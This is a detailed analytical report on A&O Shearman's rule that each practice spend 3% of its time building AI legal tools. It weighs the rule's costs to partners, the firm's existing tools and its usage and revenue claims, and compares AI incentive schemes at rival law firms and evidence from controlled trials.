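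Current partners already pay towards pensions for former Shearman partners. The firm expected to put $20.1m into their unfunded retirement plan in the year to April 2026, or about $37,000 for each equity partner. A younger partner could fairly say that the AI plan only partly makes up for this, although the older partners who pay for it may not be the ones who benefit from the pensions.

The cost also varies between practices. A practice of 100 lawyers must find 5,400 hours a year for building tools. If it is so busy that every hour displaces paid work, it gives up about $2.8m in fees at the average price. A practice of the same size with enough spare time gives up no fees. When the partners share one pool of profit, the busy practice's loss falls on all of them. But in a performance review, a partner in the busy practice who brings in less because her associates are building tools could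 look weaker than a colleague whose associates had time to spare. The firm could correct for this by adding the value of the building hours back to each practice's fees before it judges the partners.

Partners with valuable clients have another reason to leave building tools to junior lawyers. Much of their bargaining power comes from knowing things that colleagues don't, such as which terms a particular lender will accept. If a partner puts that knowledge into a tool, the firm keeps it when she leaves, and a less experienced colleague can use it to serve her clients. The firm benefits, but she may find it harder to ask for a bigger share of the profit.

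Other firms are giving partners more reason to focus on this year's fees. Rubino (2026), in *Biglaw's Lockstep Partner Compensation Is Dying*, attributes the decline of seniority-based pay to firms hiring partners from one another. *Freshfields culls partners after pay overhaul* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Freshfields, another magic circle firm, changed its pay system, then forced out some partners and reduced the profit shares of dozens of others by cutting their equity points. A&O Shearman partners who saw this may not trust a promise that their firm will reward tool-building as highly as client work.

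A&O Shearman had lost a reported 17 partners in 2026 by late June, months before it announced the AI plan (LawFuel, *A&O Shearman's Talent Drain Continues as Weil Lands Global Fund Finance Co-Head*, 2026). The seventeenth was Fiona Cumming, who had spent her whole career at the firm, joining Allen & Overy in 2005 (Peacock, *Weil takes A&O Shearman fund finance leader in latest City push*, 2026). Of the 130 partners counted in Legal Business' *Inside A&O Shearman's partner exits*, 34 left from London and 55 from the United States, both places where American firms compete hard for partners.

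Pay is a plausible reason for some of these moves. City AM's *Post merger A&O Shearman generates £2.9bn in revenue* said the firm's partner pay fell short of competitors' in its first year. But counts of departures don't show why people left, and the firm wanted some of them to go.

The AI plan on its own is unlikely to persuade many partners to leave. Profit per equity partner is $6.9m higher at Davis Polk than at A&O Shearman, so the plan's $0.2m cost would make little difference to a partner who could get an average share there. The plan matters more to partners with an offer only slightly better than their current pay, especially those who expect to retire before the tools earn anything.

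Losing even a few partners could cost the firm more than the building time. The 3% requirement could reduce fees by at most $111m. The firm earns about $5.2m of revenue for each of its 710 partners, so if the plan drove out 21 partners and they took all their clients, the firm would lose about that much again. The loss could be smaller, because clients don't always follow a partner who moves, and the firm would save some salaries if associates left too. A client that relies on a tool built with the firm also has a reason to stay when its partner goes.

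## What the firm's earlier lawyer-built tools have done

A&O Shearman's lawyers had been building AI tools for years before the firm required them to spend 3% of their time on it. Those earlier tools are the best guide to what the requirement might produce, but most of the public information about them comes from the firm or from Harvey and Microsoft, which supply the technology.

### Building a tool for loan transfers

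One recent tool is for banks that may have to move loans because of a change in EU law. From 11 January 2027, the sixth Capital Requirements Directive (CRD VI) will generally require a bank based outside the EU to have a licensed branch in an EU country before lending there. Several member states, including France and Italy, already prohibit non-EU banks from lending directly, and the directive will restrict this in countries that have allowed it, according to *Third-country bank and non-bank lending into the EU post-CRD VI* (2026). An American bank with thousands of loans to European companies may therefore want to transfer some of them, but must first find out which transfers each loan agreement allows.

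According to A&O Shearman's *AI leadership*, the firm's regulatory and finance lawyers have been working with MIG on a ContractMatrix Vantage module that reviews these transfers in bulk. The firm outlines the process there but doesn't give the module's instructions or test results, so the sample questions and numbers below are illustrative.

MIG works with lawyers across the firm to find suitable tasks. Loan transfers are a good choice because many banks face the same deadline with similar documents. A developer would be unlikely to spot this alone, whereas a regulatory lawyer can see which clients a directive will affect and a finance lawyer knows how long the documents take to read.

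The lawyers then set out the legal tests, the step that depends most on them. CRD VI doesn't define "lending". In January 2026 the LMA, the loan market's trade body, discussed the directive's effect on loan trading with A&O Shearman and Clifford Chance. According to the meeting notes (LMA, 2026), the effect will depend on what each member state regards as lending and which exemptions it allows.

The method of transfer may matter too. In a novation, a new contract replaces the old one and the buyer becomes the lender. In an assignment, the seller passes on its right to repayment but remains a party to the contract. If a country treats only one of these as lending, the module needs a separate rule for each. A lawyer also has to update the rules as national laws change.

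Lawyers and developers need to write the instructions together. Under a typical clause, the question "Can the bank transfer this loan without the borrower's consent?" has no yes-or-no answer. The agreement may require consent unless the buyer belongs to the bank's own group or the borrower has defaulted, and it may count five working days of silence as consent. A finance lawyer would split the question into four and tell the model to quote the wording behind each answer.

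Developers do most of the work on the prototype. They load the documents, connect the model and design the table of results, while the lawyers mainly explain what a bank's legal team would want to see in it.

A lawyer has to decide which of the module's answers a person must always check. Suppose the module answers six questions about each agreement and gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all six answers will be right for only 74% of agreements, and the module will make at least one mistake on about 1,300 agreements in a portfolio of 5,000. Some mistakes are harmless, such as wrongly reporting that a borrower must consent, which leads the bank to send an unnecessary letter. But if the module wrongly reports that no consent is needed, the bank may make an invalid transfer.

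The last step is to offer the module to clients. Francesca Bennetts, a MIG partner in London, said the firm built and tested a prototype early because it knew how difficult clients find regulatory change, and that it could now share the results with them. A bank will probably need help as well as software. A&O Shearman's *Markets Innovation Group* describes how MIG works with clients' systems and teams and with outside management consultants. Lawyers would also have to adapt the tests to each bank's policies.

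Building a tool requires lawyers at almost every stage, but it also requires developers, and the firm may not have enough of them. Wakeling's AI advisory practice and MIG had 30 people when the firm announced its Harvey agents in 2025, according to Legal IT Insider's *A&O Shearman partners with Harvey to launch practice-based workflow tools*. The 3% requirement supplies lawyers' time equal to about 120 full-time people. Even if all 30 were developers, each would have to support the equivalent of four full-time builders. Unless the firm spends part of the $1.1bn on more engineers, practices could end up writing more instructions than the developers can turn into software.

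### ContractMatrix and Vantage

ContractMatrix, launched in 2023, is a more general tool. Legaltech Hub's *ContractMatrix by A&O Shearman LLP* explains that it works inside Microsoft Word, where users can search libraries of their own templates and past deals, which the firm calls benches. A company lawyer negotiating a supply contract might look up how earlier contracts limited the supplier's liability, then ask the tool to draft a new clause on the same terms. The suggestion appears as a tracked change, which she can accept or reject.

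The software runs on Harvey's technology and several OpenAI models, according to *A&O Shearman*, a customer story on Harvey's website. Harvey reports that around 2,000 of the firm's lawyers use ContractMatrix daily, close to the 1,900 users that Microsoft gives. The firm's sponsor profile for LegalTechTalk, a conference held in June 2026, mentions only "hundreds" of its lawyers. That may just be loose wording, but it's a reason not to rely on the higher figure.

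Outside customers pay to use ContractMatrix online, and the firm also lists it on Microsoft's software marketplace. According to Harvey, the clients that license it include life sciences companies, financial institutions, sovereign wealth funds and technology companies. By April 2025 the firm counted more than 40 large organisations as customers, and Wakeling has mentioned discussions with hundreds more.

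In July 2025 the firm added Analyze, which compares documents with a playbook, a written list of the terms an organisation will accept. Vantage makes similar comparisons across large collections of documents. The firm has used it for a leading US bank to check contracts against playbooks that reflect the bank's regulatory requirements, according to A&O Shearman's *Artificial intelligence*.

Vantage is a closer model for the 3% requirement than ContractMatrix. Bennetts describes Vantage as holding "20–30 years' worth of legal, market and product knowledge" from the firm's lawyers. ContractMatrix can handle any type of contract in any market, according to Harvey, and it relies heavily on precedents that users supply. ContractMatrix's sales show that clients will buy software from a law firm, but they are much weaker evidence that those clients will also buy separate tools from the antitrust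 and employment practices.

### The Harvey agents and the AI Act classifier

In April 2025 the firm and Harvey announced four agents, AI systems that split a task into steps and work through them. The agents covered antitrust filings, cybersecurity, fund formation and loan review. Senior lawyers developed them with Wakeling's team and Harvey, so they are the closest precedent for what the firm now wants from every practice.

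The antitrust agent handles a tedious part of mergers. Merging companies may have to notify the competition authority in each country where their sales exceed a threshold. The agent uses their financial data to work out which of more than 130 jurisdictions require a filing, identifies missing information and drafts requests for it. Law firms often charge little for this analysis to stay competitive, so doing it faster could improve a poor profit margin.

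Wakeling said in A&O Shearman's announcement that the agents "do in minutes what previously took several hours". That appears to compare the software's running time with the time a lawyer took to do the whole task. If the old analysis took five hours, and the agent takes ten minutes but a lawyer then spends two hours checking the result, the saving is just under three hours, which is good but much less than Wakeling's comparison suggests.

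A&O Shearman uses the agents in its own work. Large companies, financial services firms and other law firms can also pay for them by subscription or by use, and A&O Shearman receives a share of the software revenue. The announcement doesn't include the percentage.

The firm's share of what customers pay matters a great deal to a practice that has given up client work to build an agent. Suppose, for illustration, that each customer pays $100,000 a year. The firm would receive $10,000 per customer at a 10% share and $30,000 at a 30% share. A busy practice of 100 lawyers gives up as much as $2.8m a year under the 3% requirement. Replacing that full amount with software income alone would take 280 customers at the lower share, or about 93 at the higher one.

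Selling to other law firms also gives competitors some of the expertise that clients pay A&O Shearman for. This is sensible for merger-filing checks that earn little anyway, but leveraged finance partners might not think it sensible for loan review. Filippo Crosara, a leveraged finance partner, described loan documents in the announcement as "highly complex and bespoke" and said reviewing them by hand took experience. If the agent lets a less experienced firm do the same review, A&O Shearman may lose more in fees than it receives from subscriptions.

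The AI Classifier is a much simpler product. Lawyers from several offices, led by Luxembourg, created it to help companies find out how the EU AI Act treats their systems. The Act sets stricter rules for riskier uses and bans some. A company's staff answer questions about how a system works and what it is for, and the classifier gives the system's risk level. The firm estimates that this would otherwise take a legal team hours.

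Despite its name, the classifier may not need generative AI. It could use a fixed set of questions and rules, with lawyers deciding which answers lead to which risk level. If such a tool counts toward the 3%, some practices might do best with software that never calls a language model.

The firm describes the classifier as a self-service tool for clients but doesn't mention a price. The firm may make most of its money from the tool indirectly, because a company that learns its hiring software is high-risk will probably want legal advice. Someone also has to maintain the tool. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, so any guidance in the tool about deadlines would have needed checking even if the risk levels stayed the same.

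### What the usage figures measure

The firm counted 558,000 activities in September 2026, a total that combines use of ContractMatrix, which it helped build, with use of Harvey, which any law firm can buy. If 2,000 lawyers each completed one ContractMatrix activity every working day that month, they would account for 44,000 activities, or 8% of the total. Harvey could account for nearly all the rest, and then the figure would mainly show that lawyers like having a general AI assistant.

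Having such tools no longer sets a large firm apart. All 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave details of their technology used legal AI tools in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026). A&O Shearman's figures, 96% of partners and 93% of lawyers, are more impressive because they count individuals rather than firms. But they may count a lawyer who tried a tool once in September the same as one who used it all day.

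The figures would be more useful if the firm reported each product separately. It presumably has the data, since it can count activities across both platforms.

### Ninefold demand and the income behind it

The firm also reported ninefold growth over twelve months in what Chronicle.lu described as "demand" for ContractMatrix AI services. Demand could refer to enquiries, users or documents processed, none of which is the same as revenue. For example, a bank that runs a large Vantage review could increase the number of documents ninefold without paying nine times as much.

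The Financial Times has put the revenue in the tens of millions of dollars. The table shows possible figures in that range, and what the previous year's revenue would have been if revenue had also risen ninefold.

| Annual revenue | Share of the firm's $3.7bn | Compared with $111m of building time | Year before, if revenue rose ninefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | 0.5% | 18% | $2.2m |
| $50m | 1.4% | 45% | $5.6m |
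| $90m | 2.4% | 81% | $10m |

Revenue could therefore have risen ninefold. At the middle figure, 40 customers paying about $140,000 each would have produced the earlier year's income. But nothing in the reported statement supports reading "demand" as "revenue", and a firm whose product income had risen ninefold would have good reason to say "revenue".

Even if the revenue is tens of millions of dollars, some of it may not be software income. "ContractMatrix AI services" could include fees for advice that lawyers give using Vantage, and the firm has won contracts to provide AI-powered legal services in several countries. Such fees are still a return on the tools, though probably at a lower margin than licences.

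Wakeling told Legal IT Insider that ContractMatrix was "a nice business that has seen a lot of growth", but the publication reported that the firm had no plans to disclose ContractMatrix's revenue. In its results for the year to April 2026, A&O Shearman listed AI-enabled services among the work that increased its profitability but gave no figure for them. The firm's total revenue rounds to $3.7bn for both that year and the year before, so a rise of a few tens of millions wouldn't be visible.

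The record supports the conclusion that a law firm can build software that outsiders pay for. It doesn't show whether the income exceeds the cost, because the firm keeps those figures private.

### Time saved, clients' opinions and missing failures

The most specific claim about time is that ContractMatrix saves about seven hours, or 30%, on an average contract review. Both Microsoft and Harvey give these figures, probably from the same estimate. If both figures are right, an average review used to take about 23 hours, which is plausible for a long negotiated agreement but far too much for a routine confidentiality agreement. Harvey's wording, "up to an estimated 7 hours on average", leaves it unclear whether seven hours is the average or the maximum.

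Neither company explains how the saving was measured. Lawyers might have timed their work on similar contracts with and without the tool, or they might have guessed. It also matters whether the estimate includes time spent correcting the tool's suggestions. At the firm's average fee of about $514 an hour, a real seven-hour saving would save a client billed by the hour around $3,600, so the client would have good reason to ask for the evidence.

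Harvey makes a bigger claim for its own software, saying it saves staff two to three hours a week on routine tasks. For the 4,000 staff Harvey mentions, that would be 368,000 to 552,000 hours over a year of 46 working weeks. Even the lower figure is well above the 216,000 hours that the 3% requirement would take. If Harvey's estimate is right, the firm could have taken the building time from hours that AI had already saved. But this is a supplier's estimate for a general product, and it doesn't show that tools built by individual practices would save as much. Controlled experiments can address that question better.

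Clients' own accounts are scarce. Chambers, which ranks law firms partly on what clients tell it, places A&O Shearman in Band 3 worldwide for contract lifecycle management, which means handling contracts from drafting to renewal. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer and the specialist firm Radiant Law are in Band 2. In published comments, one person praises A&O Shearman for an "amazing group of innovators", and another is grateful that the firm took time to introduce the tool. The comments contain no figures for faster reviews, fewer mistakes or lower bills.

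Chambers's market overview describes a shift this year from counting adoption of contract tools to asking whether they produce results, such as shorter cycle times and better-managed renewals. A&O Shearman has published little evidence of such results. Vantage won a Financial Times prize in 2025 for turning legal services into products, but the prize shows that the idea impressed the judges, not that Vantage produced those results.

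The firm's failures are even harder to find. It says it tested different approaches over four years, which suggests some worked less well than others, but in public it mostly discusses products it still promotes. Bennetts said some former sceptics had become "passionate advocates" after seeing the tools, but she didn't say how many people had tried a tool and stopped using it.

Before generative AI, Bennetts led the creation of BrexitMatrix, which combined legal analysis with document automation to carry out one large financial institution's Brexit plans, according to A&O Shearman's *Francesca Bennetts*. The Financial Times awards rated it "Standout" in 2018. The institution would have had little use for the tool after carrying out those plans. The CRD VI module could likewise become less useful once banks have dealt with their existing loans, although the firm could reuse the module's instructions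 for reading transfer clauses.

Abandoned prototypes matter for judging the 3% requirement because practices will spend time on those too. If a practice tries ten ideas and releases two, the time it took to produce those two tools includes the hours spent on the other eight. The firm could work out that ratio from its time records if lawyers log their hours by tool rather than under a single code for AI work.

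## What other firms give: hours, bonuses or cash

Other large law firms also need their lawyers' help with AI, and they support this work in different ways. Some count the hours spent on it toward a lawyer's target, some pay bonuses, and Kirkland & Ellis is spending cash on engineers. Several of these schemes are older than A&O Shearman's plan, and a few have produced results.

### Ropes & Gray's 400 hours

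In November 2025 Ropes & Gray, a Boston firm with more than 1,500 lawyers, launched a programme called TrAIlblazers for first-year associates in the United States. They can spend up to 400 of their 1,900 required hours (21%) on AI, according to Above the Law's *The Grace To Dabble*. These hours count towards the requirement even though the firm can't bill them to clients.

Associates at Ropes & Gray learn the firm's AI tools, try new ones and write prompts for client projects, the Law Gazette reported. They also meet in mentoring circles to discuss what worked. The firm collects their examples and shares them with colleagues, according to its *In Reuters, Jane Rogers and Amy Ross Discuss Launch of TrAIlblazers* (2025).

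Most of this is learning rather than building. An associate who spends an afternoon finding out where a contract tool makes mistakes gets better at using it, but her colleagues benefit only if she writes down what she found. At A&O Shearman, that afternoon might not count toward the 3%.

The 400 hours probably cost the partners less than it appears. Above the Law points out that first-years bring in little revenue and that many clients won't pay for their work. If clients would have paid for half of an associate's 400 hours, the firm gives up 200 hours of fees at its lowest rates. A&O Shearman would find it harder to keep the cost down by using first-years, because its tools need more experienced lawyers.

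Ropes & Gray's allowance is also smaller than A&O Shearman's across the whole firm. If 1,500 lawyers each had a 1,900-hour target, 3% of their time would be 85,500 hours. To match that, 214 Ropes & Gray first-years, or one lawyer in seven, would have to use their full allowance.

Ropes & Gray extended the programme to Europe in early 2026. Trainees and newly qualified lawyers there are to spend a fifth of their time testing tools and trying new ways of doing client work, according to City AM's *Ropes & Gray offers junior lawyers 20 per cent billable credit*. A newly qualified lawyer in the London office earns £165,000, so about £33,000 of that salary pays for AI time each year. The Law Gazette wrote that the firm was "encouraging" its American associates to use the hours, which makes the scheme sound more voluntary than compulsory.

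Ropes & Gray came closer to building in 2026 with a contest called the TrAIlblazer Cup. Summer associates, who are law students on placement, joined first-year associates in 25 teams across the firm's seven American offices. Each team had to build a working AI solution for a real legal task. The work was "fully billable", which must mean it counted toward the hours target, since no client was paying. Elizabeth Reza, a partner, said the credit put the contest "on the same page as all the other work".

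Ropes & Gray plans to use ideas from the contest in its everyday work, including some from teams that were knocked out. A contest is a cheap way to find ideas. But the students go back to university at the end of the summer, so someone else has to test each tool on real documents and keep it up to date. That takes the kind of time A&O Shearman is setting aside.

Holtzman Vogel, an American firm, lets associates in their first three years count up to 100 hours of AI training a year. Latham & Watkins, which has more than 3,500 lawyers, brought all 400 of its first-years to Washington in 2024 for a compulsory two-day AI course, and repeated the course in 2025.

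### Reed Smith's 50 hours

In 2018, eight years before A&O Shearman introduced its 3% requirement, the global firm Reed Smith began letting lawyers count up to 50 hours a year of innovation work toward their billable targets. Connelly, in *‘Time spent being innovative counts towards billable targets,’ Reed Smith tells lawyers*, calculated that this was about 3% of the 1,600-hour target for London lawyers. Unlike A&O Shearman's requirement, the scheme was optional.

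The firm had tested the approach throughout 2017. Lawyers sent in 30 ideas, the firm chose six, and 17 lawyers spent 364 hours on them, according to Legal IT Insider's *Innovation doesn’t magically happen*. They averaged 21 hours per lawyer and 61 per project. A&O Shearman's rule could produce 216,000 hours a year, enough for about 3,500 projects of that size.

The low total partly reflects the firm's decision to run only six projects, so it doesn't prove that lawyers were reluctant. Kari Larsen, who worked on one of them, said the credit had helped her recruit "top-talent lawyers". She took part in a scheme the firm was promoting, but it makes sense that busy people are easier to recruit when the hours count.

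One team built Breach RespondeRS, a free app that helps companies deal with the differing American state laws on data breaches. Others automated contracts and studied past healthcare cases for trends. Lawyers also wrote a white paper on blockchain, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Reed Smith Rolls Out ‘Innovation Hours’ Towards Billable Targets* (2018). A white paper isn't a tool, but an A&O Shearman practice that is short of its 5,400 hours in March will be tempted to count similar work as "building".

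For 2018, Reed Smith chose five projects that directly involved or affected clients and gave each project 12 weeks. A deadline and a client help keep a project on track, but this approach suits small, well-defined tools better than something like ContractMatrix, which A&O Shearman has been extending for three years.

By 2021, Reed Smith let lawyers count up to 140 hours a year of unbilled work, including innovation projects, pro bono cases and up to 50 hours of diversity work (Reed Smith, 2021). Associates could also use some of the hours to attend depositions or deal closings. Because all these activities shared the same 140 hours, an associate who spent them all on pro bono cases would have got no credit for building a tool.

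Hours credit can greatly affect an associate's pay. Vault, which publishes associates' reviews of law firms, reports that Reed Smith requires 2,000 hours and moves associates who miss that target to a lower pay tier from their third year.

### Bonuses for using AI

Since 1 May 2026, the City of London firm Simmons & Simmons has recognised "meaningful" use of generative AI in the bonuses of its fee-earners, the lawyers and other staff whose time it charges to clients. The change widens the range of unbilled work that can count toward a bonus, according to *Simmons brings in new bonus scheme to reward ‘meaningful’ use* (Cox, 2026).

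Reviewers must judge quality as well as quantity to decide what is "meaningful". But a reviewer who rarely uses AI may struggle to tell a useful method from an impressive demonstration, and two reviewers may disagree.

In 2025 Simmons introduced bonuses of 25% to 40% of salary for associates who record more than 1,800 billable hours, according to Legal Cheek's *City law firms turn to bonuses*. For the most junior associates, on £120,000, that is £30,000 to £48,000. If AI work can count toward the 1,800 hours, an associate with 1,770 billable hours would have a strong incentive to describe her AI work as meaningful, because 31 hours of it would earn her at least £30,000, or nearly £1,000 an hour.

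CMS, another large international firm, offers much less. In late 2025 it introduced an individual AI bonus of up to £5,000, according to *CMS becomes latest firm to incentivise AI usage* (Peacock, 2026). Staff whose job is to develop AI can't receive it, which is reasonable because they are already paid for that work. Partners can't receive it either. This leaves out many of the people with the most legal expertise, though as owners they may gain in other ways if the tools succeed.

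A bonus is usually cheaper for the firm than hours credit. At A&O Shearman's average fee of $514 an hour, 54 hours of an associate's time are worth about $28,000 in fees, while CMS's maximum bonus is worth roughly $6,600. A firm that pays a bonus loses no fees if the associate still meets her hours target.

Shoosmiths, a British firm with more than 1,500 staff, provides the clearest result. It promised to add £1m to its bonus pool if staff entered a million prompts into Microsoft's Copilot assistant within a year. Staff reached the target four months early and the firm paid, according to Ward-Brennan (2026), in *City law firm Shoosmiths invests extra £1m in firm’s bonus pot*. That was about 670 prompts per person, or four every working day for eight months. The reward was £1 per prompt, or at most about £670 per person if shared equally.

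This shows that a fairly small reward can get people to use software more, although some of them would have used it more anyway. It doesn't show that they did better or faster work.

Shoosmiths has since changed what it rewards, setting aside a second £1m to encourage staff to earn one of four certificates. These range from a basic understanding of AI and its risks to leading the firm's strategy. Certificates are harder to fake than prompts and show what someone can do, but they don't show whether that person has built anything for colleagues.

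### What Kirkland's $500m buys

Kirkland & Ellis, the world's largest law firm by revenue, announced in May 2026 that it would spend $500m on its own AI platform. Its chair, Jon Ballis, said widely available AI tools raise "the floor for everyone, but we don't get hired for the floor". A&O Shearman gives a similar reason for its 3% requirement.

Reports differ slightly on when Kirkland will spend the $500m. Reuters, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kirkland & Ellis partner Erica Berthou demos firm’s AI engine* (2026), said the firm would invest it over three to four years, starting with $100m in 2026. Global Legal Post's *Kirkland to invest $500m building own AI platform* reported about $100m in 2026 and hundreds of millions more over the next four years. Spread over three or four years, $500m is $125m to $167m a year, or 1.2% to 1.6% of Kirkland's 2025 revenue of $10.6bn.

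Kirkland probably spends much of the money on people. It has more than 180 AI engineers and data scientists, a spokesperson told Bloomberg Law (*Kirkland's $500 Million AI Gambit Requires a Cast of Hundreds*, 2026). In June, about 50 engineers were working solely on AI, about 35 of them through outside companies. The firm was advertising nearly 40 more jobs in Chicago and Houston, including a director to run clusters of the specialised chips that AI models need. Kirkland wouldn't say whether it had bought any such chips.

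A team of 180 takes a while to hire, and Bloomberg Law concluded that the project had begun long before the announcement. Some of the $500m may therefore pay for staff the firm already had. The same may be true of A&O Shearman's total.

More than 250 Kirkland lawyers also take part, including about 100 equity partners. Kirkland therefore has seven technologists for every ten lawyers involved. With its 2025 staffing, A&O Shearman would have at most one developer for every four full-time-equivalent lawyers building tools. Kirkland's lawyers presumably give only part of their time, so its advantage in engineers per hour of lawyers' work is probably even larger than these ratios suggest.

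Having 100 equity partners involved matters at Kirkland because they know what clients ask for and can tell colleagues to use the result. A&O Shearman's practices could meet their 3% requirement without any partner's help. But Kirkland counts people rather than hours, so a partner who attends one meeting a month may count as "actively involved".

Kirkland built its first announced tool with Palantir, an American data-analysis company. The tool helps lawyers set up private equity funds, which pool investors' money to buy companies. A large investor often negotiates a side letter, an agreement that gives it special terms such as a lower fee. A fund with 200 investors may have dozens of these letters, and its managers must comply with all of them. According to *Kirkland & Ellis partners with Palantir for AI-driven private equity work* (Harris-Davison, 2026), the software helps lawyers draft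 the letters and monitor compliance, and Kirkland wants it to share its leading partners' expertise with more than a thousand of its lawyers.

Kirkland owns, or has the right to own, the technology its suppliers develop, and the suppliers can't sell it to other firms. Private Equity Wire reported that they also won't see confidential client data. A&O Shearman sells some of its tools to competitors, but Kirkland has no licence income and has to recover its spending through its own legal work. Ballis expects the platform to speed up a move from hourly billing to prices based on a matter's value.

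Kirkland's partners are paying for the platform out of current revenue. Borman, in *BigLaw’s AI Arms Race Just Escalated*, inferred that this would reduce their payouts for a time. The reduction should be modest, because Kirkland has more than 4,000 lawyers and $100m is less than $25,000 for each, compared with revenue of $2.5m per lawyer. A&O Shearman has about as many lawyers but little more than a third of the revenue, which may be one reason it is committing mainly lawyers' time.

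### Partnerships with AI companies

A firm can also build tools with an AI company's engineers. Latham announced in October 2026 that its lawyers would work with Harvey's engineers on software for setting up funds. According to *Latham teams up with Harvey to develop AI fund formation tools* (Lewallen, 2026), the software will be a separate Harvey product that combines AI agents with document analysis and project management, and Harvey could later market it to other firms.

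A&O Shearman shares in the revenue from Harvey's existing fund formation agent, and that income could fall if Harvey sells Latham's product to the same customers. Kirkland has its Palantir tool, and Bloomberg Law reported that Fried Frank, a New York firm, was considering letting clients use the firm's fund software. At least four firms are offering or developing tools for the same work, so clients will be in a good position to demand lower fees. A&O Shearman's practices might earn more from areas of law that fewer rivals have chosen.

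In April 2026, Freshfields signed a multi-year agreement with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Freshfields (2026) said it would get early access to new models and develop legal workflows with Anthropic's product teams and in-house lawyers. The two companies could later sell these tools to other law firms. Anthropic's lawyers will also use the tools, so the developers can watch a client at work, which is difficult for a firm that builds alone.

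Freshfields gave 5,700 staff access to Claude, and use rose by about 500% in the first six weeks, according to Legal IT Insider's *Freshfields and Anthropic enter multi-year collaboration agreement*. Rapid growth is normal when thousands of people have just received a new product. The figure is weak evidence of how much they use Claude and gives no information about the joint tools.

### The schemes side by side

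The table shows the main terms of each scheme. A dash marks a term that the reports described above don't cover.

| Firm | What it gives | How much | Compulsory? | What lawyers must produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A&O Shearman | Mostly lawyers' time | At least 3% of each practice's time | Yes, for practices | AI tools for their area of law |
| Ropes & Gray | Hours credit | Up to 400 hours per first-year | No | No set product |
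| Reed Smith (2018) | Hours credit | Up to 50 hours per lawyer | No | Work on a chosen project |
| Simmons & Simmons | Bonus recognition | – | No | "Meaningful" use of AI |
| CMS | Bonus | Up to £5,000 per person | No | Use of AI |
| Shoosmiths | Bonus pool | £1m, then another £1m | No | Prompts, then certificates |
| Kirkland & Ellis | Cash and lawyers' time | $125m–$167m a year | – | A platform the firm owns |
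| Latham, with Harvey | Lawyers' time | – | – | A fund formation product |
| Freshfields, with Anthropic | Staff time | – | – | Legal workflows |

Only A&O Shearman both requires lawyers to spend time on AI and specifies that they spend it building tools. The bonus schemes mainly encourage lawyers to use AI, and the hours credits let them spend time on it without falling behind on their hours targets. Under the 3% requirement, a practice head has to find the time even when nobody volunteers. That should produce more hours than Reed Smith's pilot did, but not necessarily better projects. Reed Smith could pick the best six of 30 ideas and choose people who wanted to work on them.

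### Why $1.1bn isn't more than $500m

A&O Shearman's $1.1bn and Kirkland's $500m are not directly comparable, because they cover different periods and A&O Shearman's total is mostly time, while Kirkland's seems to be cash. Law360's *Kirkland Investing $500M To Build Its Own AI Platform* described the $500m as earmarked from Kirkland's revenues. The figures below assume flat revenue and 4,000 lawyers at each firm.

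| | A&O Shearman | Kirkland & Ellis |
|---|---|---|
| Announced total | $1.1bn over five years | $500m over three to four years |
| Per year | $220m | $125m–$167m |
| Share of annual revenue | 5.9% | 1.2%–1.6% |
| Per lawyer per year | $55,000 | $31,000–$42,000 |
| Lawyers' time | More than half | Apparently extra |

Comparing only cash could reverse the order of the two firms. Since most of A&O Shearman's total is time, its cash spending must be below $110m a year, which is less than Kirkland's average. That could still be a larger share of revenue than Kirkland's, at up to 3%. But if A&O Shearman spent less than about $44m a year in cash, Kirkland would be spending more both in dollars and as a share of revenue.

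Counting the time Kirkland's lawyers spend also narrows the gap. Suppose its 250 lawyers each spend 100 hours a year on the platform. If Kirkland's lawyers bill an average of 1,800 hours a year, its revenue per lawyer works out at about $1,390 an hour, so that time would be worth $35m. Kirkland's yearly total would then be $160m to $202m, compared with A&O Shearman's $220m. At 200 hours each, it could reach $236m.

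An hour of a lawyer's time also brings in more fees at Kirkland, but it doesn't necessarily produce a better tool. If Kirkland adopted the 3% requirement and valued the time at the fees it collects, the time alone would be worth $318m a year, or $1.6bn over five years. A&O Shearman values the same percentage of its lawyers' time at about a third of that, mainly because its clients pay less per lawyer. It would be fairer to compare the number of hours and engineers behind each tool, but neither firm has announced its plan in those terms.

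### Results in money

The reported results are mostly counts of prompts, users, hours or projects. They don't show whether a scheme raised a firm's profit or reduced a client's bill.

Reed Smith had a full year of results from its pilot, but its London managing partner, Andrew Jenkinson, said the firm hadn't calculated any effect on its bottom line. He hoped that better work would attract clients and help the firm keep talented people. Only 17 lawyers took part, so any effect on the firm's total revenue would have been too small to see.

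In *Does AI Boost Profits?* (Taddia, 2025), Simmons's leaders acknowledge that it is hard to prove AI has brought financial gains, though they see lawyers using the firm's in-house tool in ways that save clients money and increase the firm's profits. This was eight months before the new bonus rules began, so it isn't evidence for them. But it suggests that a firm can be convinced AI increases its profits and still be unable to show it in its accounts, which would make it difficult to base bonuses on results.

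Kirkland gave Bloomberg Law no target for the return on its $500m. It also wouldn't say what would make it reconsider if AI that rivals can buy caught up sooner than expected. In October 2026 Kirkland told *American Lawyer* that it would stop giving the legal press its revenue and profit after 2026 (Carolino, 2026, *Kirkland & Ellis will stop reporting financial information to media*). That will soon make it harder for outsiders to judge the investment. The magazine can still estimate the figures, but Kirkland won't supply them for the years in which most of the $500m will be spent.

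## What experiments say about time saved and specialist tools

The 3% requirement makes sense only if AI saves lawyers a lot of time and tools containing a practice's expertise work better than general ones. Researchers have tested the first claim in randomised trials, whose participants were mostly law students. These trials assign people by chance to work with or without AI, so that the keenest people don't all end up in one group. There is less evidence on the second claim.

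### Time saved in trials

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first randomized controlled trial of AI assistance in legal analysis. They timed law students on realistic tasks, with or without OpenAI's GPT-4, and graded the work without knowing who had used GPT-4. It made the students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and unevenly.

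In late 2024, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues tested two newer AI tools with 127 students from the Minnesota and Michigan law schools, reporting the results in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026). Vincent AI, a legal product from vLex, looks up legal sources before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview was a general model that worked through a problem in steps before replying. Each student did two tasks with each tool and two without AI for comparison, according to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025).

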